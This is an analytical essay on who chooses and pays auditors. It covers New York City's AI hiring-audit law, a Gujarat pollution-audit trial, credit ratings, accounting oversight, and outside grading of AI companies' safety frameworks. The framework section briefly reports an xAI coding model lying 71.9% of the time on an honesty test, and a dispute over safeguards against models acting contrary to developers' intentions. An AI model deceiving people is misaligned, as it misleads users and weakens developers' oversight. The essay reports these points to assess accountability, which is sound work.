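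Wright and colleagues could not tell whether the 95% of employers without a published audit were breaking the law. Such an employer may not use hiring software. It may use some but give the score too little weight for the law to apply, or believe that it does. It may not have heard of the law, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have posted the audit where nobody can find it. It may also have seen the results and decided to hide them. The public cannot distinguish these cases, so it can confirm that some employers comply but cannot confirm that any particular employer does not. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

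Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted audits. The rate of compliance is unknown because the search could not show how many of the 267 used a tool that the law covers. If only those 14 did, every covered employer had met the duty to post an audit, but if half of the 267 did, only about one in ten had. A more thorough search for audits would not settle the question.

The employers' answers support the suspicion that the law's definition makes the law easy to avoid. Consumer Reports, a non-profit that tests products, wrote to the employers on the researchers' behalf. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. Another had published an audit with a disclaimer that, in its opinion, its tool was not covered. Some of the 23 were no doubt right, and the companies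 that replied may not be typical.

The audits that employers published looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. For *Auditing Work*, a companion study of the audit business, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed auditors. Some said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several had clients who paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post the results.

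These statements conflict with the 386 ratios less than they seem to. The 18 employers had published 13 different reports, with about 30 ratios each, and one low ratio is enough for a tool to violate the rule. The nine low ratios could all come from one report or from nine different ones. Auditors also have a commercial reason to say that tools often fail. Their accounts of clients who kept their audits private are harder to dismiss, because they hardly make the auditing business look good. Wright and colleagues also learned of an employer that had published an audit with ratios below 0.8 in two areas and taken it down before the study began. The company did not answer their questions, and it may have removed the audit because it had stopped using the tool.

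An employer with a bad result has a plausible motive to hide it, because publishing a low ratio could help a federal agency or a rejected applicant to sue. Wright and colleagues calculate that not publishing could cost an employer at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and say that a discrimination case can cost much more. The federal case they cite was settled for less, at $365,000. But an employer will also consider how likely each penalty is, and at the time the researchers knew of no complaint to the city about any employer.

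Foundations, including Omidyar Network and Open Society Foundations, funded this research, and the listed funders include no employers. Foundations can have preferences too, and Wright and colleagues clearly want stronger regulation. However, their central result is a count, and they published the archive so that others could check the count.

### What state auditors found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, an elected official who audits public bodies, reported on how DCWP had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. DCWP neither chose nor paid this auditor. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the report called the enforcement system "ineffective".

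DCWP mostly waited for complaints and received very few. The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint system by calling 311, the city's information line, with complaints about hiring tools. Three-quarters of the calls never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that an operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. Even a perfect hotline would probably have received few complaints, since applicants can seldom tell that software has rejected them or how much its score counted.

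DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits, and found one problem. The state auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, their data and methods, how companies had posted them and, in some cases, the auditor's independence. Some auditors that employers used may therefore not have met even the city's narrow definition of independence. DCWP had made little use of its own investigation procedures or of the technical experts in another city department.

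The 17 potential violations have not been proven, and several may concern the same company. The companies reviewed were also unusually compliant, since DCWP had taken the 32 names from lists that Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had published of companies with public audits. Neither the city nor the state therefore examined companies that had published no audit, where the more serious breaches would be.

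DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. The first claim is weak evidence of compliance, because the department had hardly looked. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better training and closer review of audits, with interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. But Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to research why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate all 17 potential violations the state had identified. Nobody has therefore established how many of those were real.

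Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which offers such audits, and DLA Piper is a law firm that advises employers. Both firms gain customers if employers expect stricter enforcement, so their forecasts of it deserve more caution than their figures for the Comptroller's findings, which agree with each other.

### New leadership in 2026

Enforcement may still become stricter. Samuel Levine, who had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became DCWP's commissioner after the Comptroller's report. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, describes a department with more money, more staff and a new research division, and lists algorithmic decisions among Levine's early priorities. It advises companies to make an inventory of their hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine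 gave a speech that autumn setting out an AI strategy that stressed enforcing existing laws. More staff can help with misrouted complaints and careless reviews, but employers can still avoid the law by giving a score slightly less weight.

The legal risk of publishing a bad ratio changed in 2025. In April, President Trump made a federal case less likely by telling agencies to give low priority to claims of disparate impact, in which a practice harms one group more than another and no proof of intent is needed. National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* explains that New York State wrote disparate impact into its human rights law that December. Courts in the state had largely accepted such claims already, but the explicit wording may encourage more of them, so an employer with a ratio of 0.6 still has a reason to keep it private.

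Wright and colleagues suggest defining a covered tool by what the software does, so that the law would apply to any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. They also suggest that employers submit audits in a standard format to a public register, and that the law set a minimum ratio. The new definition would do the most to end null compliance, because an investigator could establish a breach by showing that an employer used the software without an audit.

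### Auditing a tool and evaluating the law

Even perfect audits would not show whether Local Law 144 reduces discrimination. A bias audit compares groups of applicants who passed through one tool, but evaluating the law would require comparing hiring under it with hiring without it. Suppose an employer drops a tool with a ratio of 0.7 and goes back to having managers read the applications. If the managers' own ratio is 0.6, applicants are worse off even though the biased tool is gone, and no audit would detect this because the law doesn't require audits of people. Wright and colleagues heard from employers who claimed to have stopped using tools in New York, but the researchers could not say whether this raised or lowered discrimination.

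Employers paid auditors to audit their hiring tools. The main evaluations of the law itself came from Wright and colleagues and the Comptroller, whom employers did not pay. Both examined whether employers and the city did what the law requires, and neither measured the law's effects. An employer has little reason to commission a study of those effects, and its auditor has no access to other companies' records or to decisions made without software.

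*What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) is a partial exception from inside the audit business. It criticises the law's approach to data, metrics and which groups to include. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino work for Eticas.ai, which developed software to help employers comply with the law. Their experience makes their account of the technical flaws useful, but they also want other cities and states to pass similar laws, which would enlarge their market.

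In *Local Law No. 25* (2026), the New York City Council has since ordered a study and a public report on how algorithmic tools, including automated hiring tools, affect employees. The study could meet that requirement without examining what the audits changed. Connecticut has already passed a law that draws on New York's and takes effect in October 2027. It keeps the duty to tell applicants about the software but drops the compulsory audit, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Courts there may still consider an employer's own bias tests as evidence in a discrimination case, which gives employers a reason to run such tests, although they don't have to publish them.

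## The Gujarat experiment: changing who picks and pays the auditor

New York lets employers choose and pay the auditors of their hiring software. Factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, also used to choose and pay their pollution auditors. Researchers and the state's regulator changed this arrangement for some factories and left it in place for others. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that the change cut false reports of compliance by about 80% and that the dirtiest factories then polluted less.

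### Audits that cost less than the measurements

In 1995 farmers sued the state for letting industry dump waste into an irrigation canal, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), published by 3ie, which funds evaluations of public programmes and helped pay for the one in Gujarat. In response, the Gujarat High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, which had about 20,000 plants to supervise. An auditor visited each audited plant in three seasons a year and measured what came out of its chimneys and drains.

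The rules required auditors to have relevant degrees and renew their certificates every two years, and barred them from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. The board could withdraw the certificate of an auditor who filed false reports. But plants could shop around for an auditor, and those that disclosed a price paid 24,000 rupees on average. Proper measurements at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000, so Duflo and colleagues inferred that auditors often skipped some of them. Hardly anyone trusted the reports. The board's reviews were mostly a formality, and industry asked the court to abolish the audits, arguing that the board never followed up on them.

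### Four changes for half the plants

The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities, in 2009 and 2010. The researchers chose at random which plants would get the new system. In the end it applied to 233 plants, while the other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. It had four parts:

- Random assignment. The researchers drew an auditor for each plant by lot, and the plant had to use that auditor.
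- A fixed fee. Auditors received 45,000 rupees per plant from a central pool of research money, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.
- Back-checks. A back-check is a second, unannounced measurement by someone else that tests whether the first was true. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings at the same spots, typically within two weeks.
- Pay for accuracy, in the second year only. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per plant, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average stayed at 45,000.

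### How back-checks exposed false readings

An auditor who reports 140 milligrams of particulates (soot and dust) per cubic metre, just under the limit of 150, may be reporting the plant's emissions accurately. At the plants that hired their own auditors, 73% of the auditors' particulate readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, and only 7% exceeded it. Honest auditors could also have produced this pattern if plants cleaned up just enough to pass, or if officials had set the limit at a level that most plants already met.

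In either case, a second measurement would also have put most plants just below the limit. Near the end of the trial, the researchers sent back-checkers to a sample of the plants that hired their own auditors. The back-checkers found only 19% of readings just below the limit and 59% above it. So even if every violation the auditors reported was real, they had passed at least 52 of every 59 plants over the limit. The back-checkers also found more very clean plants than the auditors had, which suggests that some auditors wrote down a passing number without measuring anything.

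Plants knew when the auditor was coming and could switch on their filters for the day, which may explain part of the gap. But assigned auditors also arranged their visits in advance, and their readings were much closer to the back-checks. The table gives approximate figures, calculated from the trial's estimates for five water pollutants and three air pollutants.

| Readings within the legal limit | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
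|---|---|---|
| According to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| According to back-checkers | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Difference | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

The difference shrank by 81%. Some audit firms worked in both groups at once, so Duflo and colleagues could compare each firm with itself. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit at a plant it was assigned to than at one that had hired it, so the new system did not simply attract more honest firms. Some false reporting remained. Assigned auditors still put 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, compared with 14% for back-checkers.

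The 59% may not hold for every plant in the two regions, because the researchers did not choose plants for back-checks purely at random. Among plants that hired their own auditors, they favoured those whose auditors also worked under the new system. The board had a stake in the trial, since one of its administrators, Hardik Shah, was a principal investigator. The results embarrassed the board, which had been accepting such reports for more than a decade, but gave it an argument for reform.

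### Less pollution, but hardly more compliance

About six months after the last audits, survey teams measured pollution at plants in both groups. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, with a standard error of 0.10. (A standard deviation here is the typical spread among back-check readings.) Almost all of the reduction was in water pollution, which was 0.30 standard deviations lower. Air pollution was 0.05 lower, a difference that could easily be chance. A few extremely dirty plants that hired their own auditors enlarged the overall difference. Capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

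The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which is not statistically significant. Biochemical oxygen demand, the oxygen microbes use to break down waste, helps explain how pollution could fall without much more compliance. Where waste water received no further treatment, it averaged 191 milligrams per litre against a limit of 30, with a standard deviation of 203. A fall of 0.30 standard deviations, or about 61 milligrams per litre, would be a large improvement but would still leave the average plant at more than four times the limit.

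Only the dirtiest plants seem to have cleaned up, and they were the most likely to face severe penalties. When a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, the board threatened closure or cut off its electricity in fewer than 10% of cases. At more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70%. Accurate audits reduced pollution because a regulator was prepared to act on them, which New York's hiring law lacks.

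The new system also didn't persuade more plants to submit audits. Each year between a quarter and just over a third of the plants in each group filed none, and Duflo and colleagues suspect that these included especially dirty plants under the old system. They estimated, very tentatively, that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300.

J-PAL, the research network to which Duflo and her colleagues belong, describes the result more boldly. Its *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* says that plants cut "air and water pollutants by 28 percent", but doesn't mention that the fall in air pollution was indistinguishable from zero.

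### The half of the reform that Gujarat kept

The trial introduced the changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that each change depends on the others. With a higher fee alone, auditors could pocket the extra money or return some of it to the plant. With back-checks alone, auditors would still have a reason to be lenient, because plants rehire lenient auditors. Random assignment alone would fail if the fee did not cover the cost of measuring.

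The experiment provided some evidence on the parts that started at different times or reached auditors unevenly. When pay for accuracy began, the pollution reported by assigned auditors rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other group. Auditors who had recently been back-checked at a plant that hired them also became more accurate at such plants. Both findings suggest that checking and rewarding accuracy had effects apart from the other changes, but neither comes from a random comparison.

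Gujarat adopted only part of the package. In 2012 the board's leaders approved random assignment, fixed fees and back-checks by academic auditors. The High Court's approval took until 2015, when the board introduced random assignment by software and a fixed fee, which the plants now pay themselves. As of 2019, according to 3ie, the board had not introduced on-site back-checks, and its officials reviewed the audit reports instead. 3ie suggests that a lack of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors, may explain the delay. J-PAL writes that the board has integrated "the tested reforms" and doesn't mention the missing back-checks. The 80% fall in false reports is therefore not evidence of how well Gujarat's present system works, which is hard to measure without back-checks.

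Italy provides some evidence on random assignment alone. Starting in 2011, and at different times in different towns, it replaced auditors chosen by the mayor with auditors assigned by lot. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, found that towns subject to the reform ran larger surpluses and repaid more debt. The effect was strongest where the risk of a captured auditor had been highest. It also increased with the auditor's expertise, so a lottery may lose some of its benefit if it assigns auditors with less expertise than those the mayors would have chosen.

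Two other Indian states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, consulted on versions of the Gujarat system, but as of 2019 they still let plants certify their own compliance. In August 2025 India's environment ministry issued national audit rules that assign auditors at random and bar them from auditing companies they have ties to, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that Indian auditing will also need pooled fees and repeat audits by regulators.

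### Could someone back-check an AI evaluation?

Gujarat's back-checkers used the same equipment and procedures as the auditors and compared the results with a legal limit. Most AI risks have no agreed instrument or limit. Suppose one evaluator reports that a model cannot help a novice make a dangerous virus, and a second finds that it can. The first may have lied, or the second may have written better prompts, allowed the model more time or set a different task. A back-check would then measure disagreement between methods as well as dishonesty, so a company could always blame the method.

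Narrower claims are easier to check. A second evaluator could rerun a random sample of the tests in a company's report, using the same model version and settings, and see whether the scores match. It could also check whether the company ran a promised test before release, or whether a safeguard blocks the requests the company says it blocks. In New York, a second auditor could recalculate impact ratios from the employer's raw data. These checks would not show whether the original tests were good.

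Random assignment also needs enough auditors to choose from. Gujarat's trial had 42 audit firms in its first year, and they did standard work that took about a day per visit. An AI evaluator may need months to learn a company's systems, and few organisations can do this work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where auditors must put a lot of work into understanding a client. A common fund for AI assessments could do the same, although longer assignments give the evaluator and the company more time to grow close.

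### When bond issuers began to pay for their ratings

In bond ratings, the payer changed in the opposite direction. A rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds, and a better grade lets the borrower pay less interest. Investors paid Standard & Poor's (S&P) for its ratings until July 1974, when it began charging the companies that issued the bonds, as its rival Moody's had done for four years.

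*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares S&P's ratings with Moody's ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose until they matched Moody's. Jiang and colleagues put the average rise at about 20% of a rating category, enough to lower interest by about 0.1 percentage points, worth $51,000 a year in 1974. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that posed a greater conflict of interest, either because they would probably bring it higher fees or because a weaker borrower had more to gain from a better rating.

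That last result makes a general change in S&P's methods an unlikely explanation. But comparing two agencies cannot show which ratings were more accurate, and S&P may have been too harsh before the switch. Investors can also benefit from biased ratings, since a low rating may reduce the price of a bond they plan to buy. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes research in which participants biased their ratings according to the client's investment position, though less so when the rated company had sophisticated investors. Having someone other than the company pay may therefore replace one bias with another.

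The 2008 financial crisis showed why it matters who picks and pays the evaluator. Banks had bundled mortgages into securities and paid agencies to rate them. Scholl writes in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that a bank that could not get the top rating from one agency would go to a more compliant competitor. The Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies* lists such "ratings shopping" as only one of several possible causes of inflated ratings.

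The Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, defends having issuers pay the agencies that rate their securities. It points out that even among mortgage securities, those with lower ratings defaulted more often over ten years. This suggests the agencies ranked the securities in the right order, but the order can be right even if every rating is too high, and investors who bought top-rated securities relied on the rating itself.

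### Why the United States did not assign raters at random

After the crisis, Senator Al Franken proposed that a board assign an agency to each new security of this kind. Representative Brad Sherman, who backed the idea in the House, complained that under the existing system "the home team selects the umpire". The Senate included the proposal in the financial reform bill it passed in May 2010. Resistance in the Senate and from the Obama administration then weakened the proposal, according to The Nation's *Is Credit Rating Agency Reform Being Lost in the SEC Shuffle?*. The final law required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, to introduce the system unless it found an alternative that would better serve investors and the public (U.S. Code, 2010).

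The law also required a study first. The SEC staff's *Report to Congress on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2012) examined random assignment and two alternatives, and the commissioners expressed no view. One alternative was to pay rating agencies differently. The other was to expand an existing programme that gives agencies the issuer did not hire access to the data behind a rating, so that they can publish their own. This would have worked rather like a back-check. According to the law firm Orrick, the staff recommended a roundtable for supporters and critics to discuss the options. The assignment system never came into force. Congress had left the decision to the SEC, which could keep studying the question, and as long as it did not act, the rating agencies and issuers that preferred the old system kept it.

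### Enron and the inspection of auditors

Congress chose a different remedy for financial auditing after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved misleading accounts. Andersen also sold Enron consulting services, so a strict audit would have risked its consulting income as well as its audit fee. In 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which restricted the other services that auditors may sell to the companies they audit. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a non-profit that registers auditors, inspects their work and can fine them. Three former SEC chairmen wanted to make companies change auditors regularly. Congress did not adopt this, and companies still choose and pay their auditors.

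The oversight board's inspections seem to have made investors trust accounts more. According to Chicago Booth's *2015-16 IGM Year in Review*, the accounting researchers Leuz, Maffett and Gipper studied this effect by using differences in when inspections began to affect each company. They found that share prices responded more strongly to a company's earnings news once its auditor came under the new oversight. This is evidence that investors believed the figures more, but only indirect evidence that the figures became more accurate.

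The inspections provide a more direct measure. Inspectors record how often an auditor approved a company's accounts without enough evidence, though the accounts may still have been correct. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) gives the rates for the four largest audit firms, whose clients make up about 80% of the US stock market by value.

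| Year of inspection | Inspected audits with too little evidence |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26% |
| 2023 | 26% |
| 2024 | 20% |
| 2025 | 8% |

Two decades after the reform, inspectors still found serious gaps in a quarter of the audits they examined. Those audits may not be typical, but this is a poor record for a profession with so much oversight. The fall to 8% is too large to be chance, but it could mean either that audits improved or that inspectors became more lenient. The SEC had recently replaced all but one of the oversight board's members and cut its budget, and in 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the board. The CLS Blue Sky Blog post suggests that the board's members removed some of the inspectors' findings, but calls this speculation because the law keeps the process secret. In Gujarat, the researchers hired the back-checkers and could compare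 two readings from the same chimney. The public sees only the board's final findings on American auditors, so it cannot tell whether the audits or the inspections changed.

Punishing a bad auditor is also difficult when there are only four large ones. Andersen's clients left it after Enron, but Scholl writes that governments have since avoided destroying another big accounting firm for fear of leaving even fewer. He notes that the accountants of FTX, a failed cryptocurrency exchange, were fined only $745,000. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms, so its board could have barred a dishonest one and given its plants to another.

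## Outside grades for AI companies' safety frameworks

Several organisations grade AI companies without a contract or any right to enter their premises. A company cannot fire these graders for being strict, since it never hired them. But they have to work mostly from what the company chooses to publish, whereas Gujarat's auditors could enter a factory and measure its chimney emissions.

### The AI Safety Index

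The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies. The institute (FLI) is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI, and it published this fourth edition in July 2026. FLI's staff collect facts about each company on 37 topics, called indicators. Six cover how the company tests for danger, nine cover current harms, such as reported incidents and scores on safety benchmarks, and ten cover how openly it shares information. There are four indicators each for the company's safety framework, its plans for controlling future systems that might outperform humans, and its governance and treatment of whistleblowers.

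The staff gathered evidence until 3 June 2026 from technical documentation, research papers, benchmark results and news reports. They also sent every company a 35-question survey, which five answered. It covered matters that companies seldom disclose, including financial ties to the outsiders who test their models.

FLI then gave the evidence to seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Yi Zeng, the founding dean of an AI safety institute in Beijing. Each expert assigned letter grades in the areas they knew, using an absolute standard, and decided how much weight to give each indicator. FLI averaged the experts' grades in each of the six areas, then averaged the six results to get an overall score on a scale where an A is 4.0 and a C is 2.0. It keeps each expert's grades confidential.

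| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Previous edition | Grade for safety framework | Answered survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | C- | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | D- | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | D | No |
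| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not graded | F | No |

FLI's results chapter gives OpenAI a C+ for the same 2.28 that gets a C in the scorecard. The C is probably right, because Anthropic's 2.66 would be a B- if FLI rounded to the nearest grade. If so, OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02, and its apparent decline since the last edition may be trivial. The grades are also not perfectly comparable over time, since FLI added indicators on safety incidents and military use, and one expert is new. Four of the seven experts were already on the panel for the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), which makes comparison easier.

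Anthropic received the best grade for its safety framework. The experts credited it with detailed definitions, an officer responsible for the framework and commitments to outside review, but criticised it for weakening its promise to pause development. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened similar promises. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D- for safety frameworks despite having published none, partly because they have safety teams.

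### SaferAI's 65 criteria

SaferAI, a French non-profit, grades only the text of the frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies on 65 criteria, such as whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept. The criteria are based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A criterion scores 0% if the framework never mentions it and 100% if the treatment is exemplary. Firm commitments ("we will") score higher than tentative ones ("we may consider").

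The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance, meaning who decides and who checks. One researcher scored the first three groups and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores for consistency. Stelling and colleagues published a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores.

Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The Emirati company G42 scored 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. Microsoft and Amazon each scored 18%, xAI and NVIDIA each 16%, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%.

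These scores are low partly because Stelling and colleagues chose a demanding standard. But a company that copied the best provision any rival had already adopted on each criterion would score 51%, nearly three times the median of 18%. The difference is largest in governance, where this company would score 75% and the median is 20%. Companies could appoint a risk officer or involve internal auditors without any scientific advance.

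Anthropic's 34% applies to the May 2025 version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic replaced that version in February 2026 and dropped its core commitment to pause if it could not meet its own safety thresholds. The Future of Life Institute says SaferAI last updated its ratings in July 2026, so anyone quoting a score should check which version it describes.

### The Midas Project's log of broken promises

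The Midas Project, a watchdog group, tracks individual promises and records on its Watchtower website when a company changes or breaks one. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher describes several entries, including one about Google, whose framework commits it to re-evaluating a model whenever an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

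On 12 February 2026 Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer reasoning. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, up from 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A Google spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's evaluations applied. When the Midas Project asked again, Google added that it had run further safety evaluations and that these had shown Deep Think to be safe for release. Google brought out Gemini 3.1 Pro a week later and published a separate safety document for it. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

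The inference is plausible but unproven. Even if it is right, the quoted promise is to evaluate, and Google says it did. According to the public record, Google published no new evaluation when a much stronger system went on sale, but the record doesn't show whether the evaluations Google mentioned were adequate or finished before the launch.

### Well written, followed, effective

A company may not follow a well-written framework, and even following it faithfully may not make anyone safer. Public documents help with these problems to very different degrees.

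Anyone can read a framework and judge how well it is written, though readers will disagree about what counts as "partially addressed". A clear provision may still be a bad one. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company gets credit for setting a danger threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch a dangerous model. It also gets credit for promising an outside audit even if it then picks an auditor with little independence.

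Outsiders can show that a company broke its framework if the company has published both a precise promise and the relevant result. xAI's framework of August 2025 barred it from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, according to Gallagher, xAI released a coding model that had lied 71.9% of the time. xAI replied that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding, a claim readers can judge for themselves because they have both the rule and the score.

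When a rule is vaguer, people dispute what it means. In February 2026 OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex as highly capable in cybersecurity. Critics read OpenAI's framework as requiring safeguards, at that level, against the model acting contrary to its developers' intentions. OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said these safeguards were meant only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, an ability it said it had no robust way to measure. Two outside analysts, Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz, found the wording clear enough, but no independent body could resolve the dispute before release.

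No public document can show whether a framework reduces harm, because that would require knowing how the company would have behaved without it. Stelling and colleagues describe the link between better frameworks and lower risk as an assumption. FLI grades current harms, but a company may have few reported incidents because it has a good framework, few customers, or effective public relations.

FLI's overall grade is an average of its grades for each area. If a company's information-sharing grade rose from D+ to B+, its overall score would rise by a third of a point, about the difference between a C and a C+, even if its models were no less dangerous. FLI also publishes the separate grades, which are more useful than the average.

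### Who pays the graders

The graders still have interests of their own. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a 2026 newsletter commentary, describes Jaan Tallinn, a co-developer of Skype, as SaferAI's primary funder. Tallinn also led Anthropic's first large funding round, of $124 million, in May 2021, and attends its board meetings as an observer. According to the commentary, an Anthropic researcher advises SaferAI on technical projects, including the ratings, and SaferAI publishes no policy on disclosing conflicts of interest. The commentary includes no reply from SaferAI or Tallinn.

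The grant records confirm part of this. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $311,000 for SaferAI from Tallinn, of which $111,000 depends on other donors also giving. He is therefore a substantial funder, though the list does not show what share of SaferAI's budget he provides. The list does show how many other people and organisations involved in the grading receive his money.

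| Recipient | Role in the grading | Recommended from Tallinn, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| SaferAI | Rates frameworks and supplies evidence to FLI | $311,000 |
| AI Lab Watch | Runs another scorecard and supplies FLI with its list of safety research | $371,000 |
| Center for AI Safety | Supplies benchmarks to FLI | $289,000 |
| Encode | Its president is on FLI's panel | $516,000 |
| Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Its director is on FLI's panel | $311,000 |

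Outside assessors recommend these grants, but Tallinn decides how much weight each assessor gets and can adjust the amounts at the end. One of FLI's criteria for selecting its panel was that members have no conflicts of interest. FLI may not consider it a conflict when an investor in a graded company gives a grant to an expert's organisation, or it may not have checked for such grants.

Tallinn also co-founded FLI and is one of its five directors. According to FLI's *Finances* page, it takes no money from AI companies, and its largest donor by far is Vitalik Buterin, a computer programmer who has no say in its decisions. Tallinn has donated and takes part in decisions under the same conflict-of-interest policy as the other directors. An earlier version of the page named him as the only donor who influences FLI's positions. The stated ban covers gifts from companies, so it would not stop an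 Anthropic shareholder from donating.

Tallinn's interests do not all favour Anthropic. He is a former investor in and director of DeepMind, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Jaan Tallinn*, and SaferAI placed Google DeepMind fifth. FLI also received early funding from Elon Musk, whose company xAI got an F, though that gift is about a decade old.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a larger funder with a closer personal connection to Anthropic. It recommends grants with money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and is the dominant philanthropic funder of AI safety. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* points out that Coefficient Giving's co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined Anthropic's staff in January 2025. The commentary found no evidence that this has influenced any grant. Its figures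 need care because it gives $336 million both as Coefficient Giving's support for AI safety since 2017 and as its grants to all causes since 2011.

SaferAI has a more direct tie to G42, which came third. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, as Stelling and colleagues disclose in two footnotes. G42's governance score of 38% was second to Anthropic's. A company advised by the people who wrote the test will naturally produce a framework that covers what they look for, so the score need not reflect favouritism. But readers cannot tell how much of G42's third place comes from better risk management and how much from knowing the test.

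### Does Tallinn's money explain Anthropic's first place?

SaferAI has repeatedly marked Anthropic down, which is some evidence against favouritism. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* counts three downgrades, but its figures show only two, from 2.2 to 1.9 out of 5 and then to the equivalent of 1.7 (34%). The other may be the drop to 34% from 35%, the rating recorded in beSpacific's *Are AI companies committed to a safe future?*.

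The downgrades are weaker evidence than they seem. SaferAI's first ratings covered everything a company had published, while the later ones count only the framework. For example, Anthropic described an open-ended search for unknown risks in a 2022 research paper, but under the new method it gets credit for this only if its framework promises such a search. Its score could therefore have fallen without any change in SaferAI's opinion of the company. Anthropic also stayed in first place throughout, and a grader biased in its favor would care about that if customers and regulators look mostly at the ranking.

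Anthropic's first place depends on how SaferAI weighted the four groups, and reasonable people could weight them differently. Anthropic leads OpenAI by 14 points on governance and 3 on reducing risks, while OpenAI leads by 6 on identifying risks and 7 on analysing them. SaferAI weighted each group at 25%, which puts Anthropic ahead by one point. If it had given identification and analysis 30% each and the other two 20% each, OpenAI would have led by 32.6% to 32.1%.

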